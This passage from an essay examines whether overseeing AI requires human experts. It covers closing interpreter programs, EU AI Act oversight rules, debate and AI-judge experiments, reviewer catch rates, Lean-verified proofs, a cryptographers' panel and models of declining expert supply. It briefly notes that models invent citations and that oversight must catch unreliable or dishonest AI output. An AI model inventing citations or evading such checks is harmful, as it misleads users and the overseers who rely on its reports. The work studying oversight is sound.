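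Clients may not raise pay to bring these translators back. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to use machine translations unchecked because they are increasingly satisfied with the results. That may be reasonable for a description of a shirt, where an error would do little harm, but in a hospital it could leave a patient with the wrong instructions.

*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) reports interviews with 19 professional translators working across 11 languages. Several worried that machine translation and large language models were interfering with the human work of verification. The interviews show how translators experience the tools, but not how many errors the translators miss.

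It is also uncertain whether people who only post-edit learn to translate. Someone who translates from scratch has to work out what each sentence means and then find a way to express it. A post-editor starts with the machine's translation and may accept it without noticing an ambiguity. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators suggests that someone who only post-edits would develop a weaker understanding of the work. A recent graduate in English from Beijing Foreign Studies University told China Daily that people who haven't studied the beauty of the language cannot tell whether ChatGPT's English is good.

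Post-editing could also help beginners, who would see far more translations than they could write themselves. To test this directly, researchers could train one group of students by translation and another by post-editing for the same number of hours, then plant errors in machine translations and count how many each group found. Professionals who learned before machine translation became good could take the same test, to show whether either group was approaching their level. The test would be most useful if it included subtle errors of meaning, because students can find spelling and grammar mistakes without knowing what the original says.

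### When the teachers leave

A university can refill empty seats within a year, but to reopen a closed program it first has to find teachers. Zhang reports that when Chinese universities close a program, its teachers may move to related subjects, teach general courses, work in administration, laboratories or libraries, or leave for another university. Many lose income, and those in the humanities have the most trouble finding a place in the new programs.

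The Monterey institute had 61 faculty members when Middlebury decided to let their contracts run out. Soka may hire some of them. Cooper, who had interpreted at the Paris Olympics, found extra work translating for a furniture company before her contract ended. Translators and interpreters who stop teaching often still practice, so a count of working professionals would not show the loss of teachers.

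Restarting programs is slow even for a buyer that takes over a campus and an existing curriculum. Soka still has to obtain accreditation for the programs and approval to sponsor visas for foreign students, who make up more than 40 percent of the Middlebury Institute's students. In fall 2026, the institute accepted new students only for exchanges and a certificate in Spanish community interpreting. The two-year Chinese degree survives, but without new students that fall it will normally produce no graduates in 2028.

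The teaching of rare languages is even more fragile. According to DePalma, many are taught at only one or a few American institutions and depend heavily on federal money and individual teachers. The country may have plenty of people who speak such a language at home but few with the training to interpret a trial or assess an intelligence report. Machines also translate less accurately in languages that people use less online, as William points out, so a reviewer would find the most errors in those languages.

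Machine translation also depends on human translators for its training data. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) describes how translators' judgments became training material for software through translation memories, which are databases where translators store matching passages in two languages. If fewer people translate a rare language, developers will have fewer new translations to train on and fewer specialists to test the resulting systems. AI that learns well from small amounts of data would make the shortage of translations less of a problem, but someone would still have to test it.

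Few people can interpret between Korean and English at a high level, even though Korean is not a rare language. At Monterey, Cooper expected interpreting students to listen and speak at the same time for half an hour "without flinching". Wikipedia's *Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey* describes the institute as the last American school of conference interpretation for three Asian languages. Of the three, only Chinese will have a regular degree after the sale.

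Intelligence agencies have other sources of Korean speakers, including the military's own Defense Language Institute. They can make less use of interpreters trained in South Korea, because security clearances generally require American citizenship. They also need people who can check machine translations. Korean sentences often leave out the subject, so software translating an intercepted message may supply the wrong one. An analyst who reads only the English cannot tell whether "we will move the missiles" should have been "they will move the missiles".

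Suppose 40 people with clearances can do this work at the highest level, and five of them teach it at the only program. If the program closes, the agencies will still have all 40 specialists at first and may not notice a difference. If ten of the specialists, including the five teachers, retire over the next ten years, a new program would have to recruit its teachers from the remaining 30. Those who agreed to teach would have less time to interpret or check the machine's work, and the first students would need at least two years to finish, even if already fluent in both languages.

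## Whether overseers of AI need to be experts in the field

How much an overseer of AI needs to know depends on the task, the help available and whether a simpler check can replace judgment. An analyst who knows no Korean can catch some errors in a machine translation, such as a date that contradicts another report, but cannot tell whether the software supplied the wrong subject for a sentence that omitted it. If most oversight of AI were like checking dates, a shortage of Korean specialists would do little harm.

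### Where people judge AI work

People judge AI work at four main points, from training to long after use.

| Task | What the person does | Field knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Giving feedback in training | Rates answers or picks the better of two | Little for tone and clarity, a lot for a diagnosis |
| Building tests | Writes questions and settles the right answers | Usually a lot, but from few people |
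| Reviewing output before use | Accepts, corrects or rejects a result | Often a lot, unless a simple check exists |
| Auditing afterward | Looks for patterns of error across many results | Less where later events reveal the right answer |

In training, a few experts can set a standard that software then applies to many answers. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts sorted information sources into six types and marked those under state control, and an AI judge learned to copy their decisions. On about 146 new items, it scored 0.81 for the type of source and 0.97 for state control. (The score combines how many of the judge's labels are right with how many true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

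Reviewing an AI's work before it is used is more demanding. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person who approves an AI agent's steps has to assess each one as an expert in the task would. In practice, people who get one approval request after another stop paying close attention to them.

Auditors can sometimes manage without expertise in the field. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for developers reviewing results in bulk and retraining or redesigning the system. By comparing an AI tool's reports with later biopsies, a developer who can't read scans can still see that the tool has started to miss tumors. But most translations have no comparable test that would later show whether they were accurate.

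The tasks also differ in how many experts they need. If three experts each spend an hour on every question of a 1,000-question test, the work takes 3,000 hours and is done once. Reviewing 10 million AI reports a year, at five minutes each, takes about 833,000 hours annually, or some 460 full-time staff. A shortage of experts would therefore affect review long before it affected testing, unless the few people able to write good tests were the ones who left.

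### What EU law will ask of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and override, reverse or disregard it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

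Neither article requires overseers to be qualified in the field. The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the law does not define competence.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as elevators.

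Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work. If regulators accept a short course on the software as enough training, the Act will create little demand for experts. If regulators expect overseers to be able to tell whether the output is right, employers in some fields may struggle to comply.

### Early experiments with non-experts

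Before researchers could test whether AI help closes the gap between experts and others, they had to show that the gap existed. For *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2023) wrote multiple-choice science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent right with unlimited web access, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Experts in the field got 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they later recognized, according to Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

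In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable AI model did better than the model alone or people without it. However, in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not. That strategy helps only when people know things the model does not, which becomes less common as models improve.

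Early tests of debate handicapped the judge in a different way, by withholding a story that both debaters had read. The debaters argued for opposite answers to a question about the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that human judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and reported that human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for judges without help.

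These judges had no access to a text, but the debaters could show them the decisive passage. A person who cannot read a scan lacks years of practice, which no quotation can supply. Carro and colleagues note in their review of this work that when debaters had no text to reveal, later experiments with AI judges found no consistent advantage for debate over letting the judge answer directly.

### Recent experiments with human judges

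Recchia and colleagues tested simple kinds of help in a setting closer to ordinary use. They asked 192 people questions from unfamiliar fields and let them consult GPT-4, which answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments helped them on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online, some with a research guide the model had written. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong.

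In the first study, someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75 percent without catching any errors. An overseer is therefore useful only if they score higher than someone who always agrees with the AI. Many experiments do not test for this because they make the AI adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time.

The debate experiment described at the start, in which non-experts raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, used claims about ten little-known technologies such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic, which helps explain why initial accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from guessing. With a single AI adviser, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Combining several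 people's judgments, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterward did not improve accuracy further.

People who were very confident after the debate were more often right. If an organization kept only judgments with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, it would keep 28 percent of them, and three quarters of those would be correct. It could send the other 72 percent to experts.

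| | Judges | Comparison | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden story | People | 74 percent with one adviser | 84 percent |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | People | 60 percent without help | 88 percent |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar technologies | Individual non-experts | 41.3 percent before the debate | 57.6 percent |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar technologies | Groups of non-experts, weighted vote | 45.8 percent before the debate | 65.3 percent |

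Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues gave experts the same questions, so we do not know how much of the gap with experts the help closed. If experts would have scored 95 percent on the technology claims, debate closed about 30 percent of the gap for individuals. The remaining gap would be much too large for a hospital or a bank.

AI models did better on these claims than any group of people. GPT-5.2 was right 84.8 percent of the time before reading any debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3 percent. A non-expert could have beaten the debate readers by asking one of these models. But this works only if the model is reliable and honest, which is what overseers are supposed to check.

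AI help may be more useful when it leaves the conclusion to the person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments, with about 72 online workers each, in which the workers checked whether an AI model's statements were true. They received only cases in which an AI rater was unsure of its verdict, and the experiments varied how much of the rater's output they saw. Workers relied too much on the rater when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, and judged better when they saw only the evidence it had found. That approach suits facts that people can look up, but would probably help less with a medical scan, where the evidence itself takes training to read.

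### Experts who miss errors or reject good advice

Experts can also be poor overseers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists diagnose patients with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not consistently improve the diagnoses, though information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although both came from the same image and could be wrong for the same reason. Given these mistakes, the researchers concluded that either the radiologist or the AI should usually decide a case alone.

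In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings in 21 percent of cases where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right, so they often noticed a problem without acting on it.

Whether such a reviewer improves the result depends on how good the AI is. Let e be the share of results the AI gets wrong, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct results that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer's verdict is final and a rejection turns a wrong answer into a right one and vice versa, review raises accuracy only if

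e × c > (1 − e) × f

With a catch rate of 44 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, review raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 18.5 percent of the time. If the AI is wrong only 5 percent of the time, the reviewer corrects 22 errors and spoils 95 correct answers in every 1,000 results. A reviewer with more expertise would catch more errors or raise fewer false alarms, but as AI improves, experts have to become more careful about rejecting its work. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed tumor does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, review can be worthwhile even when it lowers overall accuracy.

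The same pattern appears in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Working together tended to reduce accuracy in decisions and improve results in creating content. In these results, expertise therefore matters mostly relative to the AI's ability, so a radiologist who improves the results of a mediocre AI may worsen those of an excellent one.

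This average is weak evidence about current systems. Margondai and colleagues note that most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate the best language models, and that nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Recchia and colleagues add that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

Experts in a field also do not necessarily know how AI goes wrong in it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers watched specialists assess AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. The specialists checked details that an outsider might miss, such as whether a claim came from a paper's main text or a figure. But they tended to overlook the references, perhaps because they did not know that AI models often invent citations or because they had little time.

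Reference answers can also be wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for AI models, have errors in their reference answers. If a physicist made a mistake in a reference solution, a grader who trusted it would penalize a model that solved the problem correctly. Training on such feedback would teach a model to repeat experts' errors.

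Experts would still be needed in such a case, since someone would have to establish that the model's answer was right. It is usually easier to confirm a mistake that someone else has pointed out than to find it unaided. If that stays true, physicists could continue to judge models that calculate better than they do, at least on problems where a correction can be spelled out step by step.

### AI judges and the experts behind them

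When experts disagree, an AI judge may estimate their collective view better than a single expert does. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with advanced degrees and a background in computing compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who saw the same pair chose the same report only 58 percent of the time. An AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time, and with the majority of five experts on 8 of the 10 pairs.

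Suppose, as a simplification, that each pair has one truly better report and everyone's mistakes are independent. These figures would then mean that the experts, who agreed with each other 58 percent of the time, were each right about 70 percent of the time, and the AI judge about 95 percent. But with only ten pairs, the AI's agreement with experts could plausibly be as low as 54 percent, which would make it right only 60 percent of the time. The AI and the experts may also have favored the same superficial qualities, such as confident writing, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of which report was better.

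Adding more AI judges did not reliably help in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels that mixed different models and personas from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but made panels of copies of one model slightly less accurate. This fits the worry that AI checkers share blind spots, and suggests that some of the benefit of a second opinion depends on differences between the judges.

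In all these cases, researchers tested the AI judge against answers that people had already decided. An organization could then use the judge widely with few experts, but it would need experts again whenever the work changed too much for the old answers to cover it.

### The cryptographers' panel

In November 2026, experts had to judge an AI result that could have affected the security of much of the internet. An Anthropic model had found a faster way for a future quantum computer to attack some problems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems of this kind, and major web browsers already use ML-KEM.

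Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on November 16. Two weeks later, their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel concluded that the attack did not threaten the standards in practice, but it expected others to improve the attack soon. It advised organizations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers and to choose the highest security level each application can support.

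The panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards, but a reader without training in lattices could easily have reached a different verdict. The attack's running time grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, where n measures the size of each structured component, and the standards use n = 256. Putting 256 into the formula with a base-2 logarithm gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, which would be alarming because large clusters of ordinary computers can carry out about that many operations. But the formula describes what happens as n grows, and it leaves out constants and the number of components. The standards keep n at 256 and add components to become more secure.

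A false alarm would also have been harmful. An overseer who acted on the naive calculation might have ordered people to replace their keys quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warned that people who rushed to do this could make mistakes that exposed more data than the attack did.

According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), software had already checked the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. This check could establish that the theorem about growing lattices was true, but not what it meant for the security of phones or banks.

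The case is weaker evidence for the value of unaided expertise than it may seem. The panel used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate its cost, and Ryan reports that Anthropic had already said in its own paper that the attack was impractical against the two standards. The cryptographers' contribution was an independent judgment from people whom banks and governments had reason to trust. No one has tested whether AI models from another company would have reached the same conclusion without the cryptographers.

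Assessing the cryptographic results also took few people. CIRG lists 21 members, most of them at universities. NIST, which issues the American standards, said on December 3 in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A field can meet this kind of demand with a few dozen specialists, but they must already be trained, because two weeks is too short to train them.

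### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics comes closest to oversight without experts. In a formal proof, software checks every step against the basic rules of logic, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it holds. Until recently, writing such proofs took a lot of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

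Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models then proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 working days to read it all. Human review of the whole proof is therefore impractical, but it is also unnecessary because the computer has checked it.

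People still have to check that the computer proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement in the code is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this at once, but someone who knows only how to run the software might not.

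The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check, because it takes only a few lines of Lean and uses definitions that experts have already reviewed. Some theorems need much more checking. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups. As of November 2026, the mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of these 26 groups. The strongest evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof worked, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

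A paper and its Lean code can also prove different things. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper proved an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, while the code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw Lean code with the paper could easily assume it did.

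Even when the Lean theorem matches the written one, its proof may follow a different route. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. The Lean code still proves the theorem it states, but a physicist who wants to reuse a step from the written proof cannot assume that the computer has checked it.

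Formal checking therefore reduces what experts must read from millions of lines to a few lines or a few thousand, and leaves them mainly with judging what those lines mean. It helps less in other fields. A programmer can sometimes state precisely what software must do and have a machine verify that it does so, but nobody has a formal definition of a good translation or a correct diagnosis.

### Whether experts remain the last word

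Some mathematicians and computer scientists think human understanding is part of what makes a result reliable. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that people come to believe a theorem only after others have read, criticized and generalized it and absorbed it into their own work. They think human attention is the scarce resource and that hundreds of unread proofs will use it up. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but says that until he has studied them himself, accepting them is "basically an appeal to authority."

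The argument also applies to fields without formal proofs. If an AI judge and the AI it checks disagree about a translation from Korean, someone has to decide which is right. A person who cannot read Korean can only compare the two systems' track records, which were established by people who could. On this view, experts can delegate most of the checking, but oversight still depends on a few people who can examine a case themselves.

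Others think that oversight will have to work without experts because AI produces too much for them to read and is increasingly better than they are. On the GPQA questions, for example, the best model in 2023 scored 39 percent, well below the experts, but models passed them within roughly a year. On tasks like these, an expert who disagrees with a model is more likely to be wrong than right. Other AI systems can also provide independent checks. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs establish different lower bounds on the calculation's size but reach the same conclusion.

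Much of this disagreement depends on whether errors become visible without anyone's judgment. When errors show up as a program that crashes, a proof that fails to compile or a biopsy that contradicts the patient's report, non-experts and machines can do most of the oversight. When only someone who knows the field would notice the error, as with a fluent mistranslation, the experiments so far give little reason to think that non-experts with AI help can replace experts. Even in the strongest result for non-experts judging unfamiliar technologies, they were wrong about a third of the time.

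The evidence seems to suggest that overseeing AI takes fewer experts than reviewing every output would, but that those experts must be very good. If so, a country that lost a fifth of its average programmers might oversee AI about as well as before, while losing a few dozen lattice cryptographers or Korean interpreters could leave nobody able to judge an important case. However, every member of the cryptographers' panel was once a student with no special ability to judge lattices, and it is hard to tell at that stage which students will become that good.

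## How a fall in entrants would reach the supply of qualified reviewers

Most of the people who can judge AI's work in 2026 chose their field years or decades earlier. If fewer students choose it now, the number of experts will not change until today's entrants finish training. It will then fall slowly, because each class is a small part of a profession.

### From entrants to experts

Next year's experts are this year's, minus those who leave, plus those who finish training:

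experts next year = (1 − d) × experts this year + c × people who began training L years earlier

Here d is the share of experts who retire, die or change jobs each year, c is the share of beginners who become independent experts, and L is the number of years that takes.

Suppose a profession has 30,000 experts and one in thirty leaves each year, so 1,000 leave and 1,000 new ones replace them. If 12 percent fewer people start training from now on, only 880 will qualify each year once the smaller classes finish. The profession is then 120 people short after one year, or 0.4 percent. After n years, the shortfall is

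12 percent × [1 − (29/30)ⁿ]

This comes to 3.5 percent after ten years and 5.9 percent after twenty, and never exceeds 12 percent. But if entry stops completely for five years, the profession shrinks by 16 percent, and ten years after entry returns to normal, it is still 11 percent smaller than it would have been.

The formula assumes that experts of all ages are equally likely to leave. If everyone instead worked for exactly 30 years, the ten-year shortfall would be 4.0 percent and the five-year stop would reduce the number of experts by 16.7 percent, so this assumption makes little difference. Whether the profession was already growing or shrinking matters more.

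Graduating classes in computing were about five times as large in 2024 as in 2008. In a simplified example, the class of 2008 has 100 people, earlier classes are about the same size, later ones grow at a steady percentage rate to 500 in 2024, and everyone works for 40 years. There would then be about 6,600 graduates of working age in 2024, nearly two thirds of them from classes after 2008. Ten more classes of 500 would bring the total to about 10,600. If those ten classes were a fifth smaller, roughly the recent fall in enrollment, the total would be about 9,600, which is 9 percent lower but still 46 percent above the 2024 level.

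Radiology is much smaller, with 1,238 people matched to American diagnostic training places in 2026. Applicants fell by 15.5 percent, but only 2.4 percent of places went unfilled in the main Match. If new radiologists would otherwise just replace those who leave, and every class were 2.4 percent smaller, the profession would have 0.7 percent fewer radiologists ten years after the first smaller class qualified. If every class were 15.5 percent smaller, the shortfall would be 4.5 percent.

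An older group can shrink faster than one in thirty a year. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the Polish study mentioned at the start, covered 19 doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience. If they each retire after 40 years, about half will have retired in about 12 years, compared with 20 years at the rate of one in thirty.

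In a very small field, chance also matters. If one in thirty interpreters leaves each year, about six of the 40 in the earlier example would be expected to leave in five years, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from two to eleven. The chance that at least one of the five who teach leaves in that time is 57 percent.

### Beginners who practice with AI

Counting experts this way assumes that new experts are as skilled as earlier ones, which may be wrong if AI does the exercises that used to build skill.

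In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant able to write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 percent difference, though it is about 15 percent of the total. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

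The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Within the AI group, people who had the assistant write or debug most of their code averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations averaged 65 percent or more. But only two to seven people followed each pattern of use, and stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

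The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the comparison was unfair because the group without AI also lacked ordinary aids such as code completion. The experiment may therefore have compared having tools with having none. Participants also worked under time pressure and took the quiz immediately, whereas a teacher checking what students had learned might wait before testing them.

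A later experiment deals with two of these objections. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, compared computer science students who used ChatGPT with others who could search the web, and tested them again after 48 hours. They analyzed results from 55 students.

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89 percent | 69 percent |
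| Recall immediately afterward | 41 percent | 53 percent |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39 percent | 52 percent |

The ChatGPT group did better work but remembered less of it, and the memory gap was still there two days later. But some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions. People probably remember code they wrote better than code they pasted, even if they understand both equally well.

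The largest classroom trial suggests that AI's effect on learning depends heavily on how the tool is designed. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students either no AI, a standard GPT-4 chatbot, or a version designed to give hints instead of solutions. The tools covered about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum. Students with the standard chatbot did 48 percent better than those without AI on practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students with the hint version did 127 percent better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had practiced without AI. The students were teenagers in a single course, so the trial cannot show how much learning a trainee lawyer or radiologist would lose.

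*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar harm with a newer model. In one experiment with 667 people, some had access to GPT-5 for 11 fraction problems and then lost it for three more.

In at least one trial, by contrast, access to AI raised people's scores by 0.27 standard deviations when they later worked without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the trial, a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. It went mainly to people who had used the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

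Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, and none followed beginners until they were experts. The longest delay before testing in Fan's review was 45 days, in a study of 120 people where unrestricted chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test. Fan also describes records of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, where students spent less time on problems that AI could solve after ChatGPT's release. They remembered less on supervised tests and did better on unsupervised ones. These records are closer to what happens outside experiments, but other changes in those years could have contributed to the results.

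### Experts who lose practice

Budzyń and colleagues provide the main evidence that AI can reduce the skill of people who are already experts. After the four Polish clinics introduced AI, they used it on some dates and not on others. The study compared 795 procedures from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The drop in adenoma detection described earlier, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, was a relative fall of about a fifth. It remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

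The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, per procedure (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They may therefore have missed mostly less dangerous growths, though advanced ones were too rare for a precise comparison.

Other changes at the clinics could explain the drop. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Catrinescu notes that three months is too short for doctors to learn that a growth they missed has turned into cancer. Such news might prompt them to look more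 carefully again.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
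|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

The increase from 31.9 to 36.3 percent among the less experienced doctors disappears after adjusting for differences between patients, so they do not seem to have learned from the AI either. Some of them did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise in the odds of finding a polyp. That range excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 31 percent, though the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which doctors may be most likely to miss.

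The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a person's attention might slip while they rely on AI and recover afterward. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at one center and also found no decline in doctors' detection without AI. The team included developers of the AI, and none of the doctors were beginners.

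Lost skill among existing experts would reduce oversight much faster than a fall in enrollment would. If every expert in a profession became a fifth less able to find errors, the immediate effect would be about the same as losing a fifth of the experts, while a 12 percent cut in entrants would take ten years to reduce their number by 3.5 percent. But experts may recover their skill with some practice, whereas replacing a missing class takes a whole training period.

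Never-skilling would reduce the supply of expertise as slowly as a fall in enrollment, because it affects only new experts. If each class were 12 percent smaller, the profession's total ability would be about 3.5 percent lower after ten years. If the members of those classes were also 15 percent less able, it would be about 7 percent lower. The 15 percent is hypothetical, since a quiz on one programming library cannot be used to predict how well someone will review code later.

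The loss is larger in the main version of Catrinescu's simulation, where the firm eventually needs 74 percent as many seniors as it had in 2022 but trains only enough to sustain 37 percent. This shortage comes from the loss of suitable practice, so enrolling more students would not fix it.

### Who leaves

If 12 percent of entrants leave a field, it could lose anywhere from none to all of its best future reviewers, depending on who leaves. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 entrants would have become good enough to judge the hardest cases. If 120 of the 1,000 leave at random, the field loses about six of those 50. If the 50 are twice as likely to leave as the others, it loses about 11. If only the least committed entrants leave, it may lose none.

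There is little direct evidence about which students leave because of AI. In the study of American majors by Long and colleagues, students with low test scores responded less to changes in pay. If students respond to forecasts about AI in the same way, those who leave would be stronger than average. The steep fall in computer science at top universities is consistent with this.

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, predicts that the people with the most training will leave. In Cao's model, buyers pay the same average price for all work once checking its quality costs more than the check is worth. That price may cover the cost of generating text with AI but not years of study. The experienced translators who refuse badly paid post-editing fit this prediction, but they are responding to pay that has already fallen, and many may still translate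 for other clients.

However, the students who stay may be the most committed, and the talented ones may lose less by using AI. Bergh and Vassar cite earlier research in which more capable learners criticized the AI's suggestions and worked them into their own reasoning, while struggling learners were more likely to accept them uncritically. Fan describes a study of competitive programmers by Yao, in which relying on AI during practice predicted smaller gains for people who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not for those who used it as a complement.

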